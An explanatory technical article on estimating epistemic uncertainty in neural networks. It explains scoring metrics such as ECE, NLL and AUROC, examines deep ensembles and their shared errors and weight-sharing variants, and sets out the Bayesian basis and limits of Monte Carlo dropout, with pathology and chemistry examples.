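# Estimating a neural network's uncertainty with unlabelled data, compared with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

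## What epistemic uncertainty is and how estimates of it are scored

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each label the input might have. Uncertainty estimation is the study of when those probabilities are reliable. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of their unreliability that comes from having too few labelled examples to learn from. Two standard ways to estimate it are deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from a different random start. Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions from one network, each made with a different random set of its units switched off. Both methods train only on labelled examples. Unlabelled inputs are often much easier to get, and a separate line of research tries to use them.

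Pathology gives a typical case. One hospital trains a classifier to tell tumour from normal tissue in small patches cut from microscope slides, and a second hospital wants to use it. The second hospital has plenty of slides but no labels, because labelling takes a pathologist's time. The public dataset Camelyon17 is similar, except that its labelled training patches, about 302,400 according to *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023), come from three hospitals. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 600,030 unlabelled patches from another hospital. Its standard network, trained only on the labelled patches, correctly classified 90.6% of patches from the training hospitals and 82.0% from the new one. Accuracy at the new hospital varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation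 of 7.4 points, and fell to 70.8% without random changes to the colours and shapes of the training images. Differences in how hospitals stain their slides probably explain part of the gap between hospitals.

The second hospital could tolerate that drop if the network's probabilities fell along with its accuracy, because a pathologist could then check the uncertain patches by hand. If the network still assigns 99% to its wrong answers, the pathologist can't tell from the probabilities which patches to check.

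A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels, and more labelled patches would not resolve it. The patch may be blurred, for example, or show tissue on which pathologists themselves disagree. Uncertainty is epistemic when more labelled data would resolve it. For example, a patch may be clear but stained unlike anything in the labelled set, in which case labelled patches from the new hospital would help the model classify it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the input features. Tissue that is ambiguous at low magnification may be clear at high magnification, so the uncertainty is irreducible only if the magnification cannot be changed.

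Bayesian statistics makes the epistemic part precise. A network is a fixed formula with adjustable numbers, its weights *w*, and ordinary training returns a single setting of them. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps a probability distribution over settings. The prior p(w) is that distribution before any labels come in. The posterior p(w | D) is the distribution after the labelled data D have shifted probability towards the settings that fit them. To predict the label y of a new input x, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability:

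p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The result is the predictive distribution. With few labels, many settings remain plausible, and they can give very different predictions on an unfamiliar patch. As labels accumulate, the posterior narrows, and the epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice the average is over a small number M of networks, either the members of an ensemble or the variants that dropout produces.

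### Splitting the uncertainty of one prediction

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For C classes with probabilities p₁ to p_C it is H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, which is zero when one class has all the probability and ln C when every class has the same share. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy of the predictive distribution measures total uncertainty, with the two kinds mixed together. The usual way to separate them is a subtraction:

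I(y; w | x, D) ≈ H[average of the M predictions] − average of the M entropies

The second term on the right represents the aleatoric part because it is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the weights were known (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022). The difference is the mutual information between label and weights, which *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes as "the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing the model parameters". In an ensemble, the members stand in for samples of the weights. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, equates the mutual information with the members' disagreement on that input.

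Suppose one network gives a patch a 0.9 probability of tumour and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both networks instead give 0.5, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The averaged prediction alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. More labels should help to decide between the networks in the first case, but in the second the networks agree, so judging by these two alone, the uncertainty comes from the patch itself.

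Mutual information depends on variety among the sampled networks to reveal epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give 0.99 to the wrong answer, their mutual information is zero. It can also be low when the networks differ but none is confident, which Gillis and Trappenberg list among the criticisms of the measure. For example, predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite classes, but their mutual information is only 0.020 nats, so nearly all of the uncertainty is counted as aleatoric.

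### Scoring the estimates

An ordinary dataset has one label per input and no record of the true probabilities, so researchers cannot check an uncertainty estimate directly. They use indirect scores instead, each of which measures something different.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among the patches that a calibrated network classifies with 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top class, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the n predictions:

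ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a classifier, A, labels 100 patches. Its confidence is 0.9 on 60 of them and it gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. On the other 40, its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65. With one bin for each group, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. With all 100 in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.74, so the ECE is only 0.04, because underconfidence in the second group partly cancels overconfidence in the first. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates can miss some forms of miscalibration and depend heavily on the number of bins. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists further faults: bins with few predictions make the estimate noisy, the standard version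 covers only the top class, and the value tends to fall as the test set grows, which makes results from test sets of different sizes hard to compare.

A more basic limit is that a useless classifier can have a perfect ECE. If classifier B gives every patch a 0.5 probability of tumour, and half the patches in the test set are tumours, its ECE is 0. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that returning the overall frequency of each label for every input yields "perfectly calibrated but uninformative predictions". The two classifiers score as follows.

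| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 74% | 50% |
| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.588 | 0.693 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.194 | 0.250 |
| AUROC for own errors (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest (the table averages over the classes as well). Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This is why both rank A above B, while ECE ranks B above A. However, both combine accuracy with calibration, so a better NLL may come from better accuracy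 alone.

NLL and the Brier score also treat confident mistakes differently. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, the NLL for that prediction is 6.9, about as much as the total for 65 correct predictions made at 0.9. At a probability of one in a million, the NLL doubles to 13.8, while the Brier score barely changes because it cannot exceed 1. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) describes this as a milder penalty on confident errors. Which score is preferable depends on how harmful a confident error is. In a cancer clinic, NLL may be the better choice because it is harsher, though a few extreme predictions can then dominate the average.

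ECE, NLL and the Brier score depend only on the predictive distribution, so the pair of networks at 0.9 and 0.1 would get the same scores as the pair at 0.5 and 0.5. These metrics therefore cannot be used to check whether a method has separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly.

The remaining measures work with mutual information or any other uncertainty score, because they use the score only to rank inputs. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The meaning of an AUROC value depends on which cases count as positive.

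In one use, the positives are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in the labelled training data. A common test feeds pictures of house numbers to a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles. The test needs no class labels, and every method faces the same positives and negatives, so *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) accepts it for comparing methods. But a high value does not show that the probabilities are right, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such methods confuse being uncertain with being OOD. For example, a blurred patch from a hospital that supplied training data is uncertain but not unusual, while the plausible networks may all agree on a patch that is unusual.

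In the other use, the positives are the model's own errors, which is closer to what the pathologist with limited checking time wants to know. An accurate model does not necessarily score well. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), the most accurate of four baseline methods reached an average AUROC of only 0.584 for its own errors. Comparing models by this score can be misleading because each model errs on different inputs and so faces a different test. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation* rejects direct comparison for that reason.

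AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not measure calibration. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) simulates two models whose confidences differ by a constant shift. Both have an AUROC of 0.82 for their own errors, but their calibration differs. Likewise, changing classifier A's 0.9 to 0.8 and its 0.6 to 0.65 reduces its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.59. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC, which seems the sensible minimum. Researchers dispute whether any score tests epistemic uncertainty in particular, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) finds that different tests rank the methods differently.

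Every score above except AUROC for OOD inputs needs labels from the place where the model will be used, which the second hospital lacks. Scores from the training hospitals are a poor substitute. When Ovadia and colleagues increasingly distorted test images, networks that had been well calibrated on undistorted images lost much of their calibration.

### High-dimensional inputs and high-dimensional networks

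"High-dimensional" can mean that an input has many values or that a network has many weights, and these cause different problems.

If each input value is divided into ten steps, three values give a grid of 1,000 cells, and a modest labelled set can put an example in each. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so its grid has 10³⁰⁷² cells. A labelled set the size of Camelyon17's could occupy at most 302,400 of them. Almost all the cells contain no labelled examples, and a network's predictions there depend on its design and random initial weights as much as on the data.

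Most of that emptiness is harmless, because real images fill very little of the space. Pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of image collections, meaning the number of variables needed to describe them, from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 150,528 values per image, they got between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 images, they got between 13 and 26. To check the method, they ran it on artificial images with at most ten free variables, and the estimates settled near ten. They also found that a classifier needed more training images as the intrinsic dimension rose, while enlarging the images made little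 difference.

So the problem is far smaller than the pixel count suggests, but 13 dimensions still make 10¹³ cells on the same crude grid. Unlabelled images are relevant because they show which parts of the space real inputs occupy, although they don't provide the correct labels there.

The second sense concerns the posterior. ResNet-50, a common image network, has about 25 million weights. A Gaussian posterior that recorded how every pair of them varies together would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ numbers, so practical methods use much cruder approximations. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that these approximations often differ substantially from a reference posterior obtained by very compute-intensive sampling.

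A network's size may also distort the disagreement measure itself. Kirsch trained simple networks of increasing width on handwritten digits and found that mutual information shrank while accuracy stayed stable. He hypothesises that a wide network already averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble does, so the networks differ less from one another. AUROC for OOD inputs improved slightly with width, so mutual information still ranked inputs usefully even though its values fell. A small value of mutual information from a large network is weak evidence that the network was trained on enough labels.

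### Where unlabelled data come from

Source data come from the same distribution as the labelled training set, and target data come from the distribution the model will be used on. Unlabelled inputs may come from either or neither, and it matters which. Sagawa and colleagues' version of Camelyon17 includes 1,799,247 unlabelled patches from the three training hospitals. These add examples of slides the network already handles fairly well, but they don't show the target hospital's staining, which appears in the 600,030 unlabelled patches from that hospital.

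The unlabelled target patches are separate from the 85,000 labelled ones used for testing, and *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components* warns that the two sets may be distributed differently. A method can therefore adapt to one sample from the target hospital and be tested on a somewhat different one.

The third kind is unrelated collections. Sagawa and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions from the internet. Researchers tested it on tasks that included tissue slides and satellite images, for which the captions were not labels. Some collections fall in between, because they show similar scenes from different places. For example, the task of recognising animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras has 819,120 unlabelled pictures from 3,215 cameras that belong to neither the source nor the target.

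## Deep ensembles

Researchers had long averaged the predictions of several networks to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using the same kind of group to estimate uncertainty. The procedure, as people now use it, has five steps:

1. Choose a network design and a proper scoring rule to train it with. Most classifiers minimise negative log-likelihood, which already qualifies.
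2. Make M copies of the network, each with its own random initial weights. The recommended default is five.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole labelled set, shuffling the examples differently each time.
4. For a new input, average the M predicted distributions with equal weight.
5. Measure how far the M predictions differ on that input, and read the result as epistemic uncertainty.

For step 5, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added up each member's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The sum equals M times the mutual information, so for a fixed M the two measures rank inputs identically. When the label is a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance is its estimate of the noise. The ensemble's variance is the average of the members' variances (the aleatoric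 part) plus the variance of their means (the epistemic part).

The original method also included adversarial training as an optional step. This adds slightly altered copies of the training examples, each shifted in a direction that increases the loss, to smooth the predictions around the labelled examples. The benefit was inconsistent, and on one dataset it shrank as the ensemble grew. The standard procedure does not use unlabelled inputs, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested using virtual adversarial training, a variant that does not need labels, to improve uncertainty estimates when some of the data are unlabelled.

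Most of the gain comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, one network had an NLL of 0.959 and misclassified 22.2% of images. Five networks reduced these to 0.809 and 19.1%, and ten reduced them to 0.789 and 18.7%.

### The original comparison with Monte Carlo dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout on ten regression datasets. The table gives NLL and root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures how far off the predictions are. Lower is better for both.

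| Dataset | NLL, MC dropout | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, MC dropout | RMSE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 3.28 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.63 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.02 | 4.11 |
| Protein | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 |
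| Wine | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Song release year | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.85 | 8.89 |

The ensembles had better NLL than dropout on eight datasets and worse NLL on two. On those two, and on Boston housing and power plant, the gap is smaller than the reported margins of error. Dropout had better RMSE on eight datasets. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to their training objective, which rewards good probabilities more than accurate point predictions. Some of the ensembles' NLL advantage may come from having each network learn the noise level. On a toy problem with 20 training points, a single network that learned the noise level gave better uncertainty estimates than the spread of five networks that did not.

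They tested classification on handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), and ensembles beat dropout when the number of networks equalled the number of dropout samples. They also tested the digit classifiers on pictures of letters. Dropout still gave highly confident predictions for some letters, while the ensemble's entropy rose much faster as they added networks. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

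These results are now mainly of historical interest. The regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, the dropout figures for regression came from the earlier dropout paper, and the ImageNet test did not include dropout.

### Why the members differ, and what their disagreement measures

A network's loss has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples. Ensemble members that reach different low points can disagree on unfamiliar patches. Kirsch describes the trained members as approximate samples from the posterior, with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) acting as an implicit prior.

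This variety depends on the loss having more than one low point. Some simpler models, such as regularised logistic regression, have a single best fit, so the members of an ensemble would be identical and never disagree, however few labels they were trained on. The usual remedy is to train each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this worsened results for neural networks. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so every member learns from less data.

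The standard ensemble therefore varies the training run but keeps the data fixed. A different labelled sample from the same hospitals would also have produced different networks, and the members' disagreement doesn't capture that variation. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates measured how much this omission matters. Their approach is frequentist, meaning it estimates how much the result would change with a different sample of data, and it needs no prior over the weights.

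They made B versions of the training set by giving every example a random weight, which imitates drawing a new dataset without discarding any examples. On each version they trained B networks with different random seeds. They also trained an ordinary ensemble of B networks on the original data. With B = 10, this meant training 110 networks per task. For ImageNet they used B = 4, which meant training 20.

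Write p(d, s) for the prediction of the network trained on version d with seed s, and E for an average over whatever its subscript names. The mutual information across all the networks then splits exactly into two parts:

data part = H[E_d E_s p(d, s)] − E_d H[E_s p(d, s)]

training part = E_d { H[E_s p(d, s)] − E_s H[p(d, s)] }

The first part measures how much the seed-averaged prediction changes from one version of the data to another. The second measures how much predictions vary across seeds when the data are held fixed. An ordinary ensemble computes this variation using the original data. The next table compares the sizes of these quantities, using the slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

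| Task | Labelled training examples | Data part ÷ training part | Ensemble disagreement ÷ training part | Rank correlation of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News (news topics) | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ensembles captured most of the training part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order. If the slopes are treated as average ratios, the training part makes up about 65% to 83% of the total. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part, and suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than adding data.

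That advice doesn't fit well with defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more labels would remove, because averaging over more seeds makes the prediction more stable without adding any labels. More labels might also shrink the training part, but its size alone doesn't show how much they would help.

Jain and Bates prove that their resampling estimate approaches the true Bayesian mutual information as the number of labels grows. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that its best weights are unique, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks. If the best weights were unique and training found them, the seed would make no difference and the training part would be zero. The proof therefore does not cover the training part, which dominated in the experiments.

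*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and argues that ensemble disagreement does not track epistemic uncertainty at all. It analyses two idealised cases. In the first, the training objective fully determines the predictions, so the members agree even if much remains unknown. In the second, it does not, and the members disagree because of randomness left over from their initial weights, by an amount that depends on a training setting. Real ensembles fall between the two cases, so the theorems do not show that disagreement is useless in practice. But they give a reason to distrust its absolute size, because a training setting could change it even if the labelled data stayed the same. The paper also notes that an ensemble can produce genuine posterior samples if its initial weights are drawn from the prior and training is anchored to them, but standard ensembles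 do not do this.

### Errors that all the members share

Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal mistakes they all share. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that methods based on the spread of predictions, including ensembles and MC dropout, are incomplete for this reason. Expected error consists of noise in the labels, variance between trained networks, and bias, which is the amount by which the average network is wrong. Jiménez and colleagues count bias as epistemic because more labels or a better model could reduce it, but comparing members cannot reveal it.

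In regression, the ensemble also counts the members' shared bias as noise in the data. Suppose the true noise variance at some input is 0.01 and every member's mean is off by 0.5 in the same direction. The variance that best fits the labels there is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, so each network learns to predict 0.26. The ensemble then gives an aleatoric variance of 0.26 and an epistemic variance of zero, although 0.25 of that variance comes from the networks' own error.

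Jiménez and colleagues tested deep ensembles on artificial data with one input variable. The curve was simple and the labels noisy on the right of the input range. On the left, where the curve was hard to fit and the labels had almost no noise, the ensemble missed the true curve, overstated the noise and reported low epistemic uncertainty. In a second test, they compared the spread of a ten-member ensemble with a reference spread, obtained by drawing 20 datasets and training ten networks on each. The ensemble's spread was smaller, as expected when the data are kept fixed. Ensembles trained on resampled data also had a smaller spread than the reference. The clearest demonstrations are one-dimensional, though they report the same pattern on a real regression dataset. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge.

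Ensembles of larger networks are used in chemistry, where neural network potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers use ensemble disagreement to decide which arrangements need a computationally intensive quantum calculation. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, trained ensembles of eight networks and compared the members' standard deviation with the actual error. For an aluminium surface and for liquid water, the errors were about ten times the standard deviation. Covering 90% of the errors would require multiplying the standard deviation by 14 for aluminium and by 7.7 for water, compared with about 1.6 for a well-calibrated ensemble with normally distributed errors. For benzene the factor was 1.4, but that ensemble used a different network design, so the difference may not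 be due to the molecule.

A factor of ten is strong evidence that the members share an error. If the eight members' errors were independent and centred on zero, their average prediction would typically be off by only about a third of the standard deviation of their predictions.

Kahle and Zipoli saw shared errors in their simplest case, two atoms at varying distance, with ten training points. Outside the range of those points, the members all deviated from the true energy in much the same way. At large distances, they all underestimated the energy or all overestimated it, depending on the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. When Kahle and Zipoli gave each unit a randomly chosen activation function, the members' predictions spread out at large distances, although some shared error remained at short ones.

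The pathologist at the second hospital faces the same risk, because five networks with the same design, trained on slides from the same hospitals, could all misread a new stain in the same way. Their agreement would then look like confidence. Mixing network designs may reduce that risk. A later section covers another approach, which trains the networks to disagree on unlabelled slides.

### Disagreement in large networks

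Members may also agree more as networks get bigger. Kirsch explains why with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose two networks give a patch a 0.9 probability of tumour and two others give it 0.1. The mutual information of the four networks is 0.368 nats. If each 0.9 network is paired with a 0.1 network and each pair is treated as one model, both pairs predict 0.5. The mutual information between pairs is then zero, even though there is no new information about the patch.

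The total disagreement among the networks is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all possible training runs, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The networks within each group still disagree, but comparing only the groups' averages misses this.

Kirsch tested this on 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10, first treating them as 24 single networks and then combining them into larger groups, up to two groups of twelve. On pictures of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, mutual information fell as the groups grew. It also gradually became worse at separating those pictures from CIFAR-10 images. Disagreement also fell in the same way in random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees.

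Kirsch's more speculative claim is that one wide network already behaves like such a group. His evidence comes from digit classifiers, with ten networks at each width. From the narrowest networks to those 128 times as wide, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.5%, while average mutual information fell from 0.040 to 0.0096 nats on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 nats on pictures of clothing, which are out-of-distribution (OOD) here. It fell by a factor of about four on digits but only two on clothing, which may explain why the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.848. Even though the ranking improved in this experiment, a fixed threshold for flagging OOD inputs chosen for narrow networks would miss more clothing pictures when applied to wide ones. The ranking may not always improve with width. Kirsch cites earlier work in which similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 became significantly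 worse at detecting OOD inputs as they grew.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single network. He extracted ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide digit classifier, and these disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But he had selected the sub-networks partly for being different from each other, so some of their disagreement comes from the selection.

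Kirsch then applied a simpler version to pretrained image models. These models divide an image into tiles and average the results before classifying it. Without the averaging, each tile or block of tiles gives its own prediction, and the blocks can serve as ensemble members. For three convolutional networks, the largest of these ensembles was better than the original model's entropy at picking out inputs with low accuracy and high negative log-likelihood (NLL), but calibration error was worse. For MaxViT, a vision transformer, ordinary mutual information did worse than the original model's entropy, and a weighted version roughly matched it. The experiment shows that parts of one transformer disagree to some extent, but it does not test whether separately trained transformers agree more as they get bigger. Kirsch says other explanations of the collapse remain possible.

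*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that disagreement between ensemble members falls only mildly as language models grow. It is proportional to N^−γ, where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, so models ten times larger would show 17% to 37% less disagreement. Total epistemic error, the loss that more data or a larger model could remove, falls faster, so disagreement reveals a growing share of it. This evidence suggests that "collapse" is too strong a word for the decline in disagreement, which mostly reflects a real reduction in error.

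Ensemble members can also agree for reasons other than network size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that members disagree very little even at ordinary sizes when the networks make predictions about linked items. The members have different weights but compute nearly the same function. The paper attributes part of this to smoothing, in which each network blends information from neighbouring items. As in Kirsch's hypothesis, averaging inside each network reduces disagreement between members.

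### Ensembles that share most of their weights

A full ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, storage and prediction of a single network. Some variants reduce only the training. Snapshot ensembles, for example, train one network with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and save a copy at each low point in the loss. Other variants also reduce storage by sharing weights. In BatchEnsemble, the members share each layer's large weight matrix, and each member has two small vectors that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the members share a million weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers.

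In *Tiny Deep Ensemble*, Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori (2024) share even more parameters between members, because they wanted a method for small battery-powered devices. Each member has its own normalisation layers and shares everything else. These layers, which most modern networks contain, rescale the signals passing through them and hold only about 1% of the parameters in the network they examined. One way to build the ensemble is to train a complete network, freeze everything except the normalisation layers, and retrain those from scratch once per member. Ahmed and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. However, members built this way all start from one trained solution, so they lose much of the variety that separate random starts provide and are likely to share more of their errors.

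Large language models make sharing almost unavoidable, because few users can train even one from scratch. The usual method starts from a pretrained model and adds adapters. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) describes the standard design, which uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The pretrained weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and member m adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

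W_m = W₀ + B_m A_m

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the thin matrices have a width of 8, W₀ holds 16.8 million numbers and each member's correction holds 65,536, 0.4% as many. The members train independently on the labelled task data, and the ensemble averages their outputs. *Soft Specialists* (2026) uses a similar set of adapters but lets them interact during training.

How much memory an adapter ensemble saves depends on how one trains it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which proposes a single-adapter method, reports that a deep ensemble's peak training memory is about three times that of ordinary LoRA, compared with 1.003 times for its own method. One would expect a factor of three from training three complete models at once. Training the adapters one after another on the same frozen model should avoid most of the extra memory use, but would take longer.

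Adapter members also share the pretrained model's mistakes. If that model has learned something false about a protein, and the labelled examples don't correct it, every member will probably repeat it. Their disagreement mainly reflects uncertainty about the fine-tuning, which may be a small part of the total uncertainty when the inputs differ from the fine-tuning data. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives related evidence from C-LoRA, an adapter-based uncertainty method that is not an ensemble. On a model with 8 billion weights, C-LoRA's calibration error was 6.5% on the kind of science questions the model was fine-tuned on, but 26% on chemistry questions and 30% on physics questions. Accuracy fell from 87% to 46% and 40%, respectively.

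## Monte Carlo dropout and other methods that use one network

Ensemble members that share weights still need separate training for the parts they don't share. MC dropout takes all its predictions from one trained network. It builds on dropout, an older technique that switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed using it to estimate uncertainty, as follows:

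1. Choose a dropout rate p, the probability of switching off a unit.
2. For every training example, draw a new random set of units and set their outputs to zero. Otherwise train as usual, with weight decay.
3. After training, keep switching units off. For a new input, run the network T times, with a different random set each time.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
5. Read the spread of the T outputs as epistemic uncertainty.

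Ordinary dropout differs only after training, when it leaves every unit on and makes a single pass with rescaled weights. If ŷ_t is the output of pass t, the MC estimates for regression are

mean = (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t

variance = [(1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t² − mean²] + 1/τ

The expression in brackets is the epistemic part, and the constant 1/τ is the noise variance of the labels. For classification, the T passes replace the ensemble members in the formula for mutual information. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave reasonable estimates. A later section compares the computation per prediction with that of other methods.

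In one of their tests, a digit classifier with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer received twelve pictures of a 1, each rotated further than the last. It classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the two classified as 5, the outputs varied so much over 100 passes that the probability of a 5 could be almost anything. A single ordinary pass could have returned a high probability without showing this variation.

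### The Bayesian argument

MC dropout is a form of variational inference, which replaces a posterior that nobody can compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. If q is a candidate from that family, the quantity to minimise is

−E_q[ln p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the labelled data D, and the second is small when q is close to the prior. Minimising their sum also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior.

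In MC dropout, drawing weights from q means setting random columns of the network's weight matrices to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the corresponding units. Estimating the first term with one random draw per example gives the ordinary dropout training loss, and the second term is approximately weight decay. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore a form of approximate variational inference. Gal and Ghahramani derive this for a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of one such function into another.

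The argument guarantees only the best fit within the dropout family. In every distribution in that family, each unit is either fully present or absent, and the dropout rate is chosen in advance. If the posterior looks nothing like that, the closest member may still be a poor approximation.

On the ten regression datasets that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later reused, dropout had a better NLL than two earlier approximate Bayesian methods. This is weaker evidence for its epistemic estimates than it seems, because Gal and Ghahramani tuned the noise level on validation data and used very small dropout rates, 0.05 or 0.005. With a dropout rate of zero, every pass gives the same output, so the model has no epistemic spread. Yet setting the rate to zero on Boston housing worsened the NLL only from 2.46 to 2.59, about the same as the 2.57 of the better earlier method.

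### What sets the spread

A single linear unit shows what can go wrong. Suppose the correct relation is y = 2x, and the model multiplies x by one weight w, with dropout on the input. On each pass the output is 0 with probability p and wx otherwise. The expected squared error at x is

p(2x)² + (1 − p)(2x − wx)²

The first term doesn't depend on w, so training sets w to 2. The passes then return either 0 or 2x, which gives

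mean = 2(1 − p)x

variance = 4p(1 − p)x²

At x = 1, the standard deviation is 1 for a dropout rate of 0.5, 0.6 for a rate of 0.1 and 0.2 for a rate of 0.01. The number of training examples, N, does not appear in the formula. For comparison, if the labels have a noise variance of 1, all the examples are at x = 1 and the prior is very broad, the exact posterior for w has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.32 after ten examples and 0.01 after 10,000.

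The spread is also unrelated to where the training examples are. It is zero at x = 0 and grows in both directions, even if every training input was near x = 10. Most implementations divide the surviving values by 1 − p to keep the average output steady, but here training would shrink w by the same factor, so the result would not change.

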